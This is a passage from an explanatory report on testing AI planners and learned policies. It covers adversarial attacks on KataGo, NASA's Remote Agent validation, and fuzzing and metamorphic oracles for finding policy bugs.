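The researchers also applied the rule to language-model agents that must call software tools correctly. The agent proposed a call, and a separate world model suggested a revision and predicted its consequences. On the BFCL benchmark, an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 69.12% of cases by itself. Its success rate fell to 22.50% when it always accepted the revision and rose to 78.12% when it used the selective rule. On another benchmark, NexusRaven, always accepting the revision raised the same agent's success rate from 56.29% to 63.21%. The world model was the same in both cases, so testing on only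 one benchmark would have led to the wrong choice about whether to always accept revisions on the other.

Even when a plan fails, it may be impossible to tell why from the record. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same record of past episodes can fit both worlds in which the planner's decision rule caused all of the lost reward and worlds in which the world model caused all of it. These worlds differ only in what would have happened if the system had taken actions it never took. In 400 pairs of simulated cases built this way, diagnoses based on the existing record were right 50.25% of the time, no better than chance. Testing the untried actions raised this to 100%.

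### Faults that survive search

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a learned network with runtime search, as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any human when it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs called *adversaries* to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

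The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result can still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version.

A second adversary, trained against the defended version of KataGo, exploits a different weakness. It leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The adversary isn't a strong player in general, since human amateurs can beat it.

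The table shows how it did against different search budgets. KataGo's budget is measured in visits, which are roughly equivalent to simulations.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

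The drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games, but search clearly helped overall. It was still an impractical defense. A search of 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. KataGo's search evaluates positions with the same network that misjudges the rings, so it can repeat the error in every line of play that stops before the capture.

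Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Years of ordinary play had not included the kind of opponent that would expose them. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

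The results don't measure how often KataGo would fail against ordinary opponents, because the adversary is designed to create conditions in which KataGo fails.

### Do defenses cover new attacks?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary later lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo network that used only 32 visits. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network when that network used 4,096 visits.

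In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when the network used 65,536 visits.

For the second defense, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which was trained against the final version of KataGo, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The third defense replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and the ring attack still worked.

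People see the successful attacks as minor variations on one idea, all about equally hard to defend against. KataGo didn't generalize across them as people do. A tester who had treated the variations as one hazard would have passed the program after testing only one of them.

Extra search was more effective against another weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily, then uses a rule against repeated positions to stop it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but as KataGo searched more, this attack lost effectiveness faster than the ring attacks did. Extra search can therefore correct for one learned fault while leaving another largely in place.

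The adversaries also used search. The one that won 81% of its games with search won only 13% without it, so testing its learned policy alone would have greatly underestimated the threat. But Wang and colleagues found that their ring adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and that more search than that gave no improvement.

### Planners and learned policies on the road

In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared the two designs more directly on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. Their planner considered 15 ways to continue along a lane, with different speeds and small shifts to the side. It simulated each for four seconds and chose the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

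The planner drove better than the learned policies in the comparison, and a version with an added learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. A simple learned network predicted the recorded human driver's path much more accurately than the planner, but it drove far worse when it controlled the car. Judging the systems by their resemblance to human driving would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

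Recorded traffic is mostly routine, so good results on it may not carry over to unusual scenes. In 2024, Marcel Hallgarten and colleagues introduced interPlan, a benchmark with rarer situations such as construction zones and crash sites. They found that neither existing rule-based planners nor learned ones could handle these scenes safely.

All 15 of the 2023 planner's candidate trajectories stay close to the center of one lane, so none of them can go around an obstacle that blocks the whole lane. More accurate predictions or a longer horizon wouldn't help, because neither would add a candidate that changes lanes.

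### When did changed conditions lead to new strategies?

Move 37 is the clearest new strategy in these experiments, and it came from a planner that could both reach an unusual option and evaluate it correctly. The limits of the search kept the behavior of the kitchen robot and the driving planner familiar. The kitchen robot usually lacked a better option and misjudged the few it had. The driving planner's list of candidates included no lane changes, which an engineer could have found by reading the list.

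In the Push-T task, changing the search budget changed the path but not the success rate. Similar changes may have occurred in the MuZero experiments, but we can't detect them from the scores. The scores show only that execution got better or worse, depending on the task, the world model and the search algorithm. Extra search mostly improved KataGo's execution too, by detecting some traps in time to avoid them.

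These experiments support a weaker claim than Millidge's: runtime search can take a system beyond its earlier behavior, but increasing the search budget often doesn't. None tested for a sudden switch like the delivery robot's at a horizon of 8. To do that, researchers would have to keep the objective and scene fixed, lengthen the horizon one step at a time, and record which plan the planner chose as well as its score.

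## How did NASA test a planner before it controlled a spacecraft?

In May 1999, a system called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched the previous October to test new technology. Spacecraft usually follow a list of timed commands that people on the ground have written and checked. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing asteroids or firing the engine for up to 12 hours, and its planner worked out on board how to achieve them. Nobody could check a plan before the spacecraft began to carry it out, so the engineers had to test the planner beforehand.

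*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, lists a risk perceived by other spacecraft engineers, which was the agent's ability to "synthesize new untested sequences in response to unexpected situations." Millidge later made much the same point about planners in general. In *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000), a longer report by the same team, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues answered the engineers' concern by arguing that the agent's autonomy was no different in kind from a spacecraft's ordinary fault protection. Fault protection also chooses commands according to the current situation, and engineers gain confidence in it through testing.

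The team also limited the damage a failure could do. When Remote Agent first started, or had to replace a failed plan, the spacecraft waited in a safe idle state while the planner worked. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut Remote Agent down.

### From goals to a plan

The planner started from a set of goals, a start time and the state of the spacecraft, including where it was pointing and whether the camera was working. Its world model was a set of constraints that engineers had written by hand. For example, the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, and the spacecraft must hold a constant direction while the engine fires. During the search, the planner also queried the navigation software for which asteroids to photograph and the attitude control software for how long each turn would take.

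Suppose one goal is to photograph an asteroid and the spacecraft is pointing at Earth. The planner adds the photograph to the plan, finds that the camera has to point at the asteroid, and adds a turn. If the turn doesn't fit before the photograph is due, the planner undoes its most recent choice and tries another, a method called *chronological backtracking*. This works badly when the mistake came much earlier, because the planner may try every combination of later choices before it reconsiders the one that caused the trouble. The team called this "thrashing". With ten later choices and two options for each, the planner may go through 1,024 combinations.

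This planner searched for a plan that met the goals and satisfied every constraint, whereas the delivery robot's planner scored plans and picked the best. Rules of thumb guided the search toward choices that were likely to work, and the planner could drop low-priority goals that it had no time for. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan of 15 to 25 activities on the spacecraft's 20 MHz processor.

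### Two ways to fail a test

In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe a test oracle for each of the two ways the planner could fail. The first oracle checked whether the planner had produced a plan within the time limit. They accepted that the planner would sometimes miss this limit, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially and some problems will always have a solution that the search can't reach in time. They aimed for a planner that succeeded on all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

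The second oracle checked whether the plan was correct. The team wrote a separate, smaller set of requirements in formal logic, because checking plans only against the planner's own constraints would have missed any mistakes in those constraints. Spacecraft experts reviewed English translations of the requirements, and a program checked every plan against the logic. The program also checked plans against the planner's constraints, which could reveal errors in the search software. A bad plan could still pass if the experts forgot a requirement, or if the English translation differed from the logic.

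### Choosing a few hundred cases out of billions

The team described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the condition of the camera and the length of a turn. Some parameters had an infinite range, so a test engineer picked between two and ten values for each, by intuition or by taking high, middle and low values. These values still give about 30 billion combinations, some of which could never occur.

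The first selection method, *all-values*, starts from a case known to work and changes one parameter at a time until every value has been tested. For 20 parameters with 73 values in total, this takes only 54 cases. If a case fails, the tester knows which change caused the failure.

The second method, *all-pairs*, makes sure that every value of each parameter appears together with every value of each other parameter in at least one test. For the delivery robot, suppose the lift may be working or broken, the fire door locked or unlocked, and the battery full or low. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

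| Test | Lift | Fire door | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | working | locked | full |
| 2 | working | unlocked | low |
| 3 | broken | locked | low |
| 4 | broken | unlocked | full |

The fourth test includes both the broken lift and the unlocked door, so it could reveal a plan that the robot adopts only when both are present. But no test combines these two conditions with a low battery, so a fault that occurs only with all three would go unnoticed.

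The number of all-pairs test cases grows slowly with the number of parameters because each case covers many pairs at once. According to Smith and colleagues, a few hundred cases are enough for a system with 80 or more parameters. But each case differs from the working one in several ways, which makes failures hard to diagnose. The team therefore also ran all-values tests, and when an all-pairs case failed, they first checked whether it shared a value with a failed all-values case.

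NASA's testers generated separate tests for three groups of inputs to leave out impossible combinations. This produced 119 all-values cases and 126 all-pairs cases. Another 22 cases tested the planner's connections to other software. The paper gives the total as 289, but these figures add up to 267. The difference of 22 may come from counting the last group twice.

A full round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks, but running the cases took only 0.1 work-weeks, so faster computers would hardly have shortened it. People spent 3 weeks updating and debugging the tests, largely because the planner's inputs kept changing, and another 1.5 weeks reviewing the results.

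The team counted the faults that each method found:

| Kind of fault | Found by all-values tests | Found only when all-pairs tests were added | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Connections to other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Changing one value at a time missed 12 of the 32 time-limit faults that the two methods found between them, but only 5 of the 42 faults that led to incorrect plans. Smith and colleagues suggest that a search often runs out of time because several constraints interact, and that changing a single value is less likely to cause such an interaction. The table covers only known faults, so we can't tell from it what share of all the faults the tests caught.

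### What the tests missed

The team had built its tests around the two missions it expected to fly, a 12-hour warm-up and a 6-day main experiment. In March 1999, two months before the flight, Deep Space 1's managers changed the requirements. They didn't want Remote Agent to switch the camera off, because that might have thermal effects, and they wanted about 12 hours of thrust instead of four days. The team replaced the 6-day mission with a 2-day one.

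New planner problems found outside the formal tests since January had led to 22 requests for changes to the planner. In most cases the planner was working as designed but couldn't find a plan in time. Nayak and colleagues give three reasons why the tests had missed such problems.

The first was a wrong assumption about how long the spacecraft took to turn. The tests used turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

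The second was the shorter mission. The 6-day version had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually fit in whatever a goal required without undoing earlier choices. Compressing the mission removed the spare time and forced the planner to backtrack, which exposed a weakness in its search. The search software and the types of goals hadn't changed.

The third was that the test generator ignored how the planner's constraints interacted. One fault depended on the exact values of three continuous quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next period for taking navigation pictures, and the length of the turn toward the first asteroid. In a simplified version, the engine start and the turn must both finish before the pictures begin, so the difficult cases are those where the two durations add up to almost exactly the time available. Testing every pair of a few chosen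 values could easily miss all of these cases, but an engineer who knew the constraint could write down the equation and test values that nearly satisfy it.

The published accounts disagree about how much trouble the new mission caused. Smith and colleagues write that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but later in the paper that moving to the 2-day mission "caused new convergence failures", in which the planner found no plan in time. Their own table counts such failures as bugs, as does the definition of reliability that Chen, Bastani and Tsao proposed for planning systems, though Smith and colleagues may have meant in the first passage that nobody had found a new mistake in the software. The second statement also agrees with the other two papers.

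### Testing where the plan changes

By this stage, repairing the planner was risky because the earlier tests had not covered the changed version. A board of senior team members voted on every proposed change to Remote Agent and rejected 18 of 66, including 6 of the last 10. The board often preferred to leave a known fault alone and choose a mission that wouldn't trigger it.

For the 2-day mission, the team arranged the goals to avoid harmful interactions between constraints whenever the planner might have to make a new plan. It then needed to check that the arrangement worked. A fault could force a new plan at any moment, and two days contain 172,800 seconds, so the team could not test every possible start time.

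But most of these start times lead to similar plans. A plan that starts three hours before a period for taking pictures might have time for some thrust first, while one that starts half an hour before might not. The plan changes form at some start time between the two. The engineers used their knowledge of the planner's model to identify 25 such boundary times by hand. They ran 88 cases with start times at, near or between the boundaries and found two new bugs. They estimated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

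The 88 cases were too few to support this figure on their own. Even if the team had chosen the start times at random and every case had passed, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3.4%. The stronger claim assumes that the planner does essentially the same thing at every start time between two boundaries, so that a few cases can represent thousands of start times. The engineers had good reason to assume this because they could read the model, but if they had overlooked a boundary, their tests might have missed an entire form of plan. The estimate also applies only to the 2-day mission and the version of the model that the team froze.

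This method would also have helped test the delivery robot. An engineer who knew the robot's model and objective could have calculated that its plan changes between horizons of 7 and 8, and tested both horizons.

### No measure of coverage

The engineers wanted but lacked a general way to tell which parts of the planner's behavior they hadn't tested. Testers of ordinary software can measure *coverage*, for example by counting the lines of code their tests run. A stricter standard is to test every path through the software, but Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) judged this infeasible for a system that must respond to so many situations (*Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*). Line coverage is also a poor guide to a planner's behavior, because the same search code can produce very different plans from different goals and constraints.

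In their paper on testing the planner, Smith and colleagues wrote that they knew of no coverage measure for planning systems, and they proposed several. One was to count how many of the model's constraints had affected a plan, and in how many different ways. Another was to look for goals that compete for the same resource. If two kinds of goal both use electrical power, the tests should include cases with too many goals of the first kind, too many of the second, and too many of the two combined. A third was to choose start times according to the amount of spare time in the plan, as the team had done by hand for the 2-day mission.

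They also worked out what it would take to test the full range of goals instead of variations on one mission. Describing up to three goals of every type would take 140 parameters. With three values for each, all-pairs testing would need only 175 cases, compared with 884 for all-values testing. But many of these cases would contain goals that no plan could achieve, and testers would have to distinguish those cases from real failures. Deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

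Without a coverage measure, the team couldn't give an objective figure for the planner's reliability or tell the mission's managers exactly which inputs to avoid. Bernard and colleagues similarly acknowledged that nobody had a method for describing how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, which made it hard to specify the limits within which it would act correctly.

Later NASA planners have relied on a similar mix of scenario tests and expert review. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) describes the system that chose observations for the satellite Earth Observing One from 2004 to 2017. Its engineers reviewed more than 80 ways it might harm the satellite, and several layers of software and hardware independently enforced the same safety rules. Scenario tests of a planner intended for the Mars rover Perseverance used about a year of the rover's operating data.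 Such data make the tests realistic but contain only situations the rover has already encountered. Chien warns that testing scales poorly as autonomous systems become more complex, because the number of cases grows so quickly.

### What happened in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on May 17, 1999. As the planner worked on its first plan, the team watched a graph of how far the plan had advanced against the number of steps the search had taken. Without backtracking, the graph is a straight diagonal line. It showed much more backtracking than the day before, when the team had run the same mission on the ground under what it believed were practically identical conditions.

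The planner produced a correct plan anyway. The team later found that the spacecraft and the ground computer had different versions of the file that listed asteroids to photograph, so the planner on the spacecraft had been solving a slightly different problem from the one on the ground.

Bernard and colleagues admitted that this had made them uncomfortable, and compared their reaction to the objections of people who distrusted autonomous spacecraft. They argued that the planner had never been given this combination of pictures but had been tested on the problem-solving needed for each one. In their view, confidence in complex behavior can come from confidence in its components. But the team's own tests had repeatedly found faults in combinations of inputs that caused no trouble separately. The first plan in flight showed that the planner could handle this particular change to its goals, but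 it was a single case.

The mission then went smoothly for most of a day. Remote Agent responded to a simulated camera fault by making a new plan, turned the spacecraft toward the asteroids, took pictures and started the engine. On the morning of May 18, the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't turned the engine off when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the controllers stopped the experiment after gathering information about the problem.

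The fault was in the *executive*, the part of Remote Agent that carries out plans. Two of its tasks were in a *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. This happened only if the two tasks took their steps in a particular order, which had never occurred in thousands of opportunities during ground runs.

A different method had already found an error of exactly this form in another part of the executive. In 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined that part with a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). One task checked whether anything had changed and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed the signal. The analysis found this error and four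 others, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Building the simplified version by hand took about 12 work-weeks, and checking it took another week. The researchers hadn't analyzed the part of the executive that failed in flight, and more than 300 hours of system testing didn't expose its error.

The team quickly wrote a repair, but the mission's managers chose to keep flying the version with the known fault because nobody had tested the repair enough and the fault was unlikely to recur in a short run. They accepted a new 6-hour mission that the team designed and tested overnight. During that run, a message about the engine failed to reach Remote Agent, which correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Remote Agent completed the experiment's remaining objectives.

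### Which failures came from planning?

The deadlock and the lost message are ordinary software failures. The executive could also run plans that people prepared on the ground, so a deadlock of this kind could have stopped a plan even if the spacecraft had no planner on board. A learned policy that sent its commands through the same software would have faced the same risk.

The searches that ran out of time were a problem specific to planning. The planner had to find a plan before the spacecraft could act on it, and the time this took depended on how the goals, constraints and start time fitted together. A list of commands prepared in advance can also be wrong, but the spacecraft doesn't have to search for it. The wrong assumption about the length of turns could have occurred in any engineering project, but for the planner, longer turns also changed which activities fitted together and how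 much searching it took to find a workable combination.

The planner did not produce the harmful new sequence that spacecraft engineers had feared, and Smith and colleagues report that it showed no faults in flight. This is limited evidence, since the experiment lasted about two days, involved only some of the spacecraft's systems, and used goals that the team had arranged to avoid known problems. The planner also had less room to produce surprising plans than one that searches for the highest score. Nothing in its search favored unusual plans, and the oracle checked its test plans against requirements that spacecraft experts had reviewed.

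## How should tests of policies and tests of planners differ?

A learned policy's action depends only on the situation, s. A planner's action also depends on its settings:

a = plan(s; H, B, C, M, w)

Testers of a policy can put nearly all their effort into finding situations where it does badly. Testers of a planner also have to vary its settings, which are the horizon, the search budget, the method that proposes candidate plans, the world model, and the weights that the objective gives to different concerns, such as speed and safety. But if they have some access to the program, they can look at the plans it rejected.

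### Searching for a policy's bugs

A policy can fail a test because the task is impossible. If the lift is broken and the delivery robot can't climb stairs, for example, no policy could get a parcel to the next floor. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a *bug* as a situation from which the policy does worse than some other policy could. Formally, a situation s is a bug when V^π(s), the policy's result from s, differs from V*(s), the best possible result. The result can be the cost of the policy's plan or whether the policy reaches the goal.

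This definition judges everything the policy does from s onward. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have an exit, but the policy always sends the robot from one room to the other. Each move is harmless by itself, because the robot could still leave from the next room. But the robot walks back and forth forever, so both rooms are bugs, even though a test of single actions would pass them.

To find such situations, Steinmetz and colleagues use *fuzzing*, a method from software testing that alters a program's inputs at random:

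1. Start a pool that contains only the task's usual starting situation.
2. Pick a situation from the pool at random and take between one and five random actions from it.
3. Add the resulting situation to the pool, and repeat until the pool has 200 situations or time runs out.
4. Run the policy from each situation in the pool, and have an oracle look for a better plan.

The random walks can also be biased toward actions after which the policy would need a long plan, since a long plan may be a sign that the policy is performing poorly. An optional filter makes the pool more varied by keeping a situation only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that is new to the pool.

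The researchers tested neural policies on ten sets of planning problems, using only problems that the policy could solve from the usual start. This table gives the share of situations in the pool from which the policy failed although success was possible, for six of the sets:

| Problem set | Solved from the usual start | Avoidable failures, unbiased walks | Avoidable failures, biased walks |
|---|---|---|---|
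| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 0% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 6 of 51 | 5.9% | 1.1% |

Three policies had a perfect record from the usual starting states, but fuzzing revealed large differences between them. The researchers found no bugs in the Spanner policy. The Gripper policy always reached its goal, but it took a suboptimal route from 90.2% of the situations in the biased pool. The Scanalyzer policy often failed to reach its goal.

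These percentages don't estimate how often a policy would fail in use. The biased walks are steered toward bad situations, and even the unbiased ones don't match the conditions of any deployment. A policy that starts in the usual place and meets no disturbance might never reach the situations in the pool. But a robot that shares a building with people will sometimes end up in situations that its own actions would not have led to.

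### Oracles that need no optimal planner

Confirming a bug is the difficult step. An optimal planner could do it, but if one were fast enough, there would be little reason to train a policy. Steinmetz and colleagues also show that estimates of the lowest possible cost don't help by themselves. If a policy's plan costs 12, a proof that every plan costs at least 8 doesn't establish whether a cheaper plan exists. The oracle has to show that one does. One of their oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue from there. If any of the resulting plans has a lower total cost than the policy's original plan, the original situation is a bug.

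A *metamorphic* oracle avoids most of this searching by comparing the policy's behavior in two related situations. Suppose the robot delivers a parcel in 12 steps when a cart is parked in the corridor, and in 15 steps when the cart is gone. Removing the cart can't make the best route longer, because every route that avoided the cart is still available. A route of 12 steps or fewer must therefore exist, so the tester can tell that the 15-step delivery is a bug without knowing the best route in either case.

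Eniser and colleagues introduced this idea to policy testing in 2022, with hand-written comparisons for three simple video games. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, automated it for planning problems. From the description of a problem, their program calculates a number D(s, t) for pairs of situations, with the guarantee that

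D(s, t) ≤ best cost from s − best cost from t

Situation t is then a bug if

policy's cost from s − policy's cost from t < D(s, t)

If s is the corridor with the cart and t is the corridor without it, D is 0. The policy's cost is 12 from s and 15 from t. The difference is 12 − 15 = −3, which is less than 0, so t is a bug. D can also be negative. If the robot can always walk from t to s in two steps, D is −2. Suppose it delivers in 10 steps from s but takes 15 from t. The difference is −5, which is less than −2, so t is again a bug, because the robot could have walked to s and finished in 12 steps.

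The more successful of the two methods stores the lowest known cost for every situation encountered so far and uses each new result to update the others. Without any search, it identified 52.7% of the test situations in the Satellite set as bugs, close to the 58.4% that all the oracles together found. In Blocksworld it found none, although the other oracles showed that at least 69.2% of the situations were bugs. Combining comparisons with search was the most reliable, identifying between 5.0% and 84.1% of the situations as bugs, depending on the problem set.

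A policy that is equally wasteful in both situations passes a metamorphic oracle, but such oracles would suit the CoinRun policy. Moving the coin from the end wall to an earlier point on the character's route makes the level easier, so a policy that collects the coin at the wall but misses the nearer one has a bug.

A year later, *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler et al., 2024) tried to steer the random walks better. Its biases favor situations where the policy's path almost loops back on itself, contains a detour, or stops getting closer to the goal. In the Scanalyzer domain, bugs made up 42.4% of the situations from unbiased walks and 73.5% of those from walks with the detour bias. But a bias based only on the cost of the policy's plan had already reached 68.2%, and the researchers doubt that further biases would gain much.

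A bug rate describes one trained network, and another network of the same design can have a very different rate. In the 2023 tests of this type of network, Gripper had the highest bug rate, 84.1%. In the 2024 tests, which used a new implementation of the same design, Gripper had the lowest rate, 0%, and the researchers presume that the new Gripper policy is optimal. The highest rate in the 2024 tests was about 93%, in a set called Elevator.

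### Bad decisions and impossible tasks

Whether a plan is the best one often doesn't matter for safety. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes. In the paper, a policy is safe from a situation only if no possible outcome leads to an unsafe state. A bug is a situation from which the policy is unsafe but another policy would have been safe. For example, a car accelerating toward a wall is a bug, but a car being hit by an object it could not avoid is not.

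If the car turned a corner 27 steps before it accelerated toward the wall, the situation at the corner also counts as a bug under this definition, even if the turn was fine. Jain and colleagues therefore work backward through each unsafe run to find the *fault*, the decision that moved the system from a situation where it could guarantee safety to one where it might not be able to. They found at least one fault in 86% of their unsafe runs, and usually exactly one.

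Checking whether a safe alternative existed took a fraction of a second in most cases. The oracle has to find only one safe policy, even if it is slow or inefficient. The problems were fairly simple, such as balancing a pole or stopping a truck before the end of a line, so checks on larger systems may take much longer.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a testing program that uses a planner as its oracle. AIProbe generates varied tasks and gives each one to the system under test and to an independent search planner. If only the planner succeeds, AIProbe attributes the failure to the system. If both fail, it classifies the task as impossible. The method needs a simulator in which the planner can try out actions. Outside small, finite worlds, a failed search is only weak evidence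 that a task is impossible.

One of the systems that Mehta and colleagues tested was a planner that had to cross a grid without touching lava. On average, 6,815 of 10,000 generated tasks were impossible. The planner solved all the others when its world model and objective were correct, but counting the impossible tasks as failures would have given it a misleading failure rate of 68%.

The researchers then removed the lava from the planner's model, the lava penalty from its objective, or both. In each case, the planner failed an average of 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks. The failures revealed a fault, but because their number was the same each time, testers couldn't tell from it whether the fault was in the model or the objective. Some of the paper's other counts need caution, because it reports about 54 failures in one comparison and 263 in another for the same unaltered aircraft collision-avoidance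 system.

### Which settings to vary in a planner

Fuzzing and metamorphic oracles also work on planners, because they rely only on a system's behavior. But the results apply to the settings the testers used. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on world-model safety, recommends varying the horizon, the number of candidate plans, the version of the world model, how common hazards are, and how much uncertainty the planner tolerates before it rejects a plan. Testers should also vary the search budget and the objective's weights.

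Testers should change the planning horizon one step at a time, since a planner can behave the same way at one and three steps but differently at two. They should also test horizons longer than the one planned for deployment, in case someone increases it later. They should measure the search budget in units the program counts, such as simulations or action sequences, because results from a budget in seconds depend on the processor's speed.

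Testers can also raise the budget as a metamorphic test of the world model. If the larger set of candidates includes all the earlier ones, the chosen plan's predicted return can't fall, and if the model is accurate, neither can its real return over the same horizon. A fall in the real return suggests that the model overestimated the return of one of the new candidates. The simulated arm that reached its target less often with a larger budget may be an example.

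A planner's method of generating candidates needs its own tests. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner can rank its candidates perfectly and still act unsafely if none of them is safe. Testers can collect situations with a known safe plan and count how often the planner proposes it. The driving planner that never considered a lane change would fail this test whenever changing lanes was the only way around an obstacle. Testers should also record how often the planner finds no acceptable plan and what it does then.

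After updating the world model, engineers can run recorded situations through both the old and new versions and examine every case where the chosen plan changes. Many of the changes may be improvements. But according to the survey, a new model can invalidate safety margins set for the old one, and a change to the objective can invalidate earlier rankings of plans.

The objective's weights matter because they interact with the horizon. Suppose the delivery robot's designers learn about the fire-door plan and add a penalty of p points for propping the door open. For horizons of five steps or more, the ordinary round's lead over the fire-door plan is

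margin = H − (3(H − 5) − p) = 15 + p − 2H

With no penalty, the robot switches to the fire door at a horizon of 8. A penalty of 5 raises the margin at that horizon from −1 to 4, so a tester who checked only there would conclude that the penalty had solved the problem. At a horizon of 12 with the same penalty, the margin is −4 and the robot props the door open again. Any fixed penalty only postpones the switch. A tester has to vary the penalty and the horizon together to discover this.

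### Reading the plans that a planner rejected

These sweeps are much more informative when testers can see the planner's scores. If the planner logs the scores of the plans it rejects, testers can see the round's score lead over the fire-door plan shrink as the horizon rises from 5 to 7. This warns them of the switch at 8 before the robot has touched the door.

The log also shows which plan is catching up. An engineer who had never thought of the fire door can read that plan and decide whether it is acceptable. The planner can produce plans for horizons of 8 to 20 on a desk computer, so the engineer can discover a harmful plan without the robot having to carry it out in a trial.

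A learned policy also has scores, such as the 0.61 for waiting and 0.31 for turning left at the junction. A small gap between scores may be a sign that the choice could change. But the scores don't describe a plan or its consequences, so an engineer can't use them to tell what the robot would do after turning left.

The two highest-scoring plans in the log will often be almost identical, such as two versions of the ordinary round with slightly different turns, so the margin between them will be small. Comparing the best plans of different kinds is more useful. Someone has to define the kinds, perhaps by which objects a plan moves or where it leaves the robot. If nobody considers doors, the fire-door plan may go unnoticed in a larger group.

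The log also contains only plans that the search examined, so pruning may keep the fire-door plan out of it. Testers can partly compensate by running the planner offline with a much larger search budget than it will have in use.

Testers could also use the margin to guide fuzzing, by biasing the random walks toward situations where the ordinary plan has only a small lead, much as Steinmetz and colleagues favored situations that led to long plans. At a horizon of 7, they might find that moving the wedge next to the fire door causes the switch. Tests that changed only the horizon would miss this, because the wedge would stay in its usual place.

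### Checking the world model on the chosen plans

A planner's scores are only as accurate as its world model, and a model can be accurate on average but wrong about the plans that the planner selects. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a learned model to make the controller perform badly, while keeping the model's fit to recorded data as good as before. The controller became much worse, but the usual measure of the model's accuracy did not show it.

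Testers should check the model on plans that the planner actually chose. They can carry out each chosen plan to its end and compare the real return with the predicted one. If the predictions are accurate for randomly selected plans but consistently too high for chosen ones, the planner is exploiting the model's errors. In normal use the robot replans after every step, so its final return comes from a mixture of plans and can't be compared with the prediction for any one of them. Testers can switch off replanning for these trials, or compare predicted and real results one step at a time.

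Carrying out the planner's chosen plan doesn't show whether a rejected plan would have been better. The survey therefore recommends a *paired-candidate* test, which scores the same set of plans from the same starting situation with both the planner's model and an independent, trusted model. The trusted model might be a detailed simulator that is too slow to use for planning.

Suppose the delivery robot is back at the junction, with the original scores, a horizon of four steps and a glass door that its model treats as open space:

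| Plan | Return predicted by the planner's model | Return predicted by the trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the glass door | 8 | −22 |
| Take the side corridor | 7 | 7 |
| Wait for the cart to leave | 6 | 6 |

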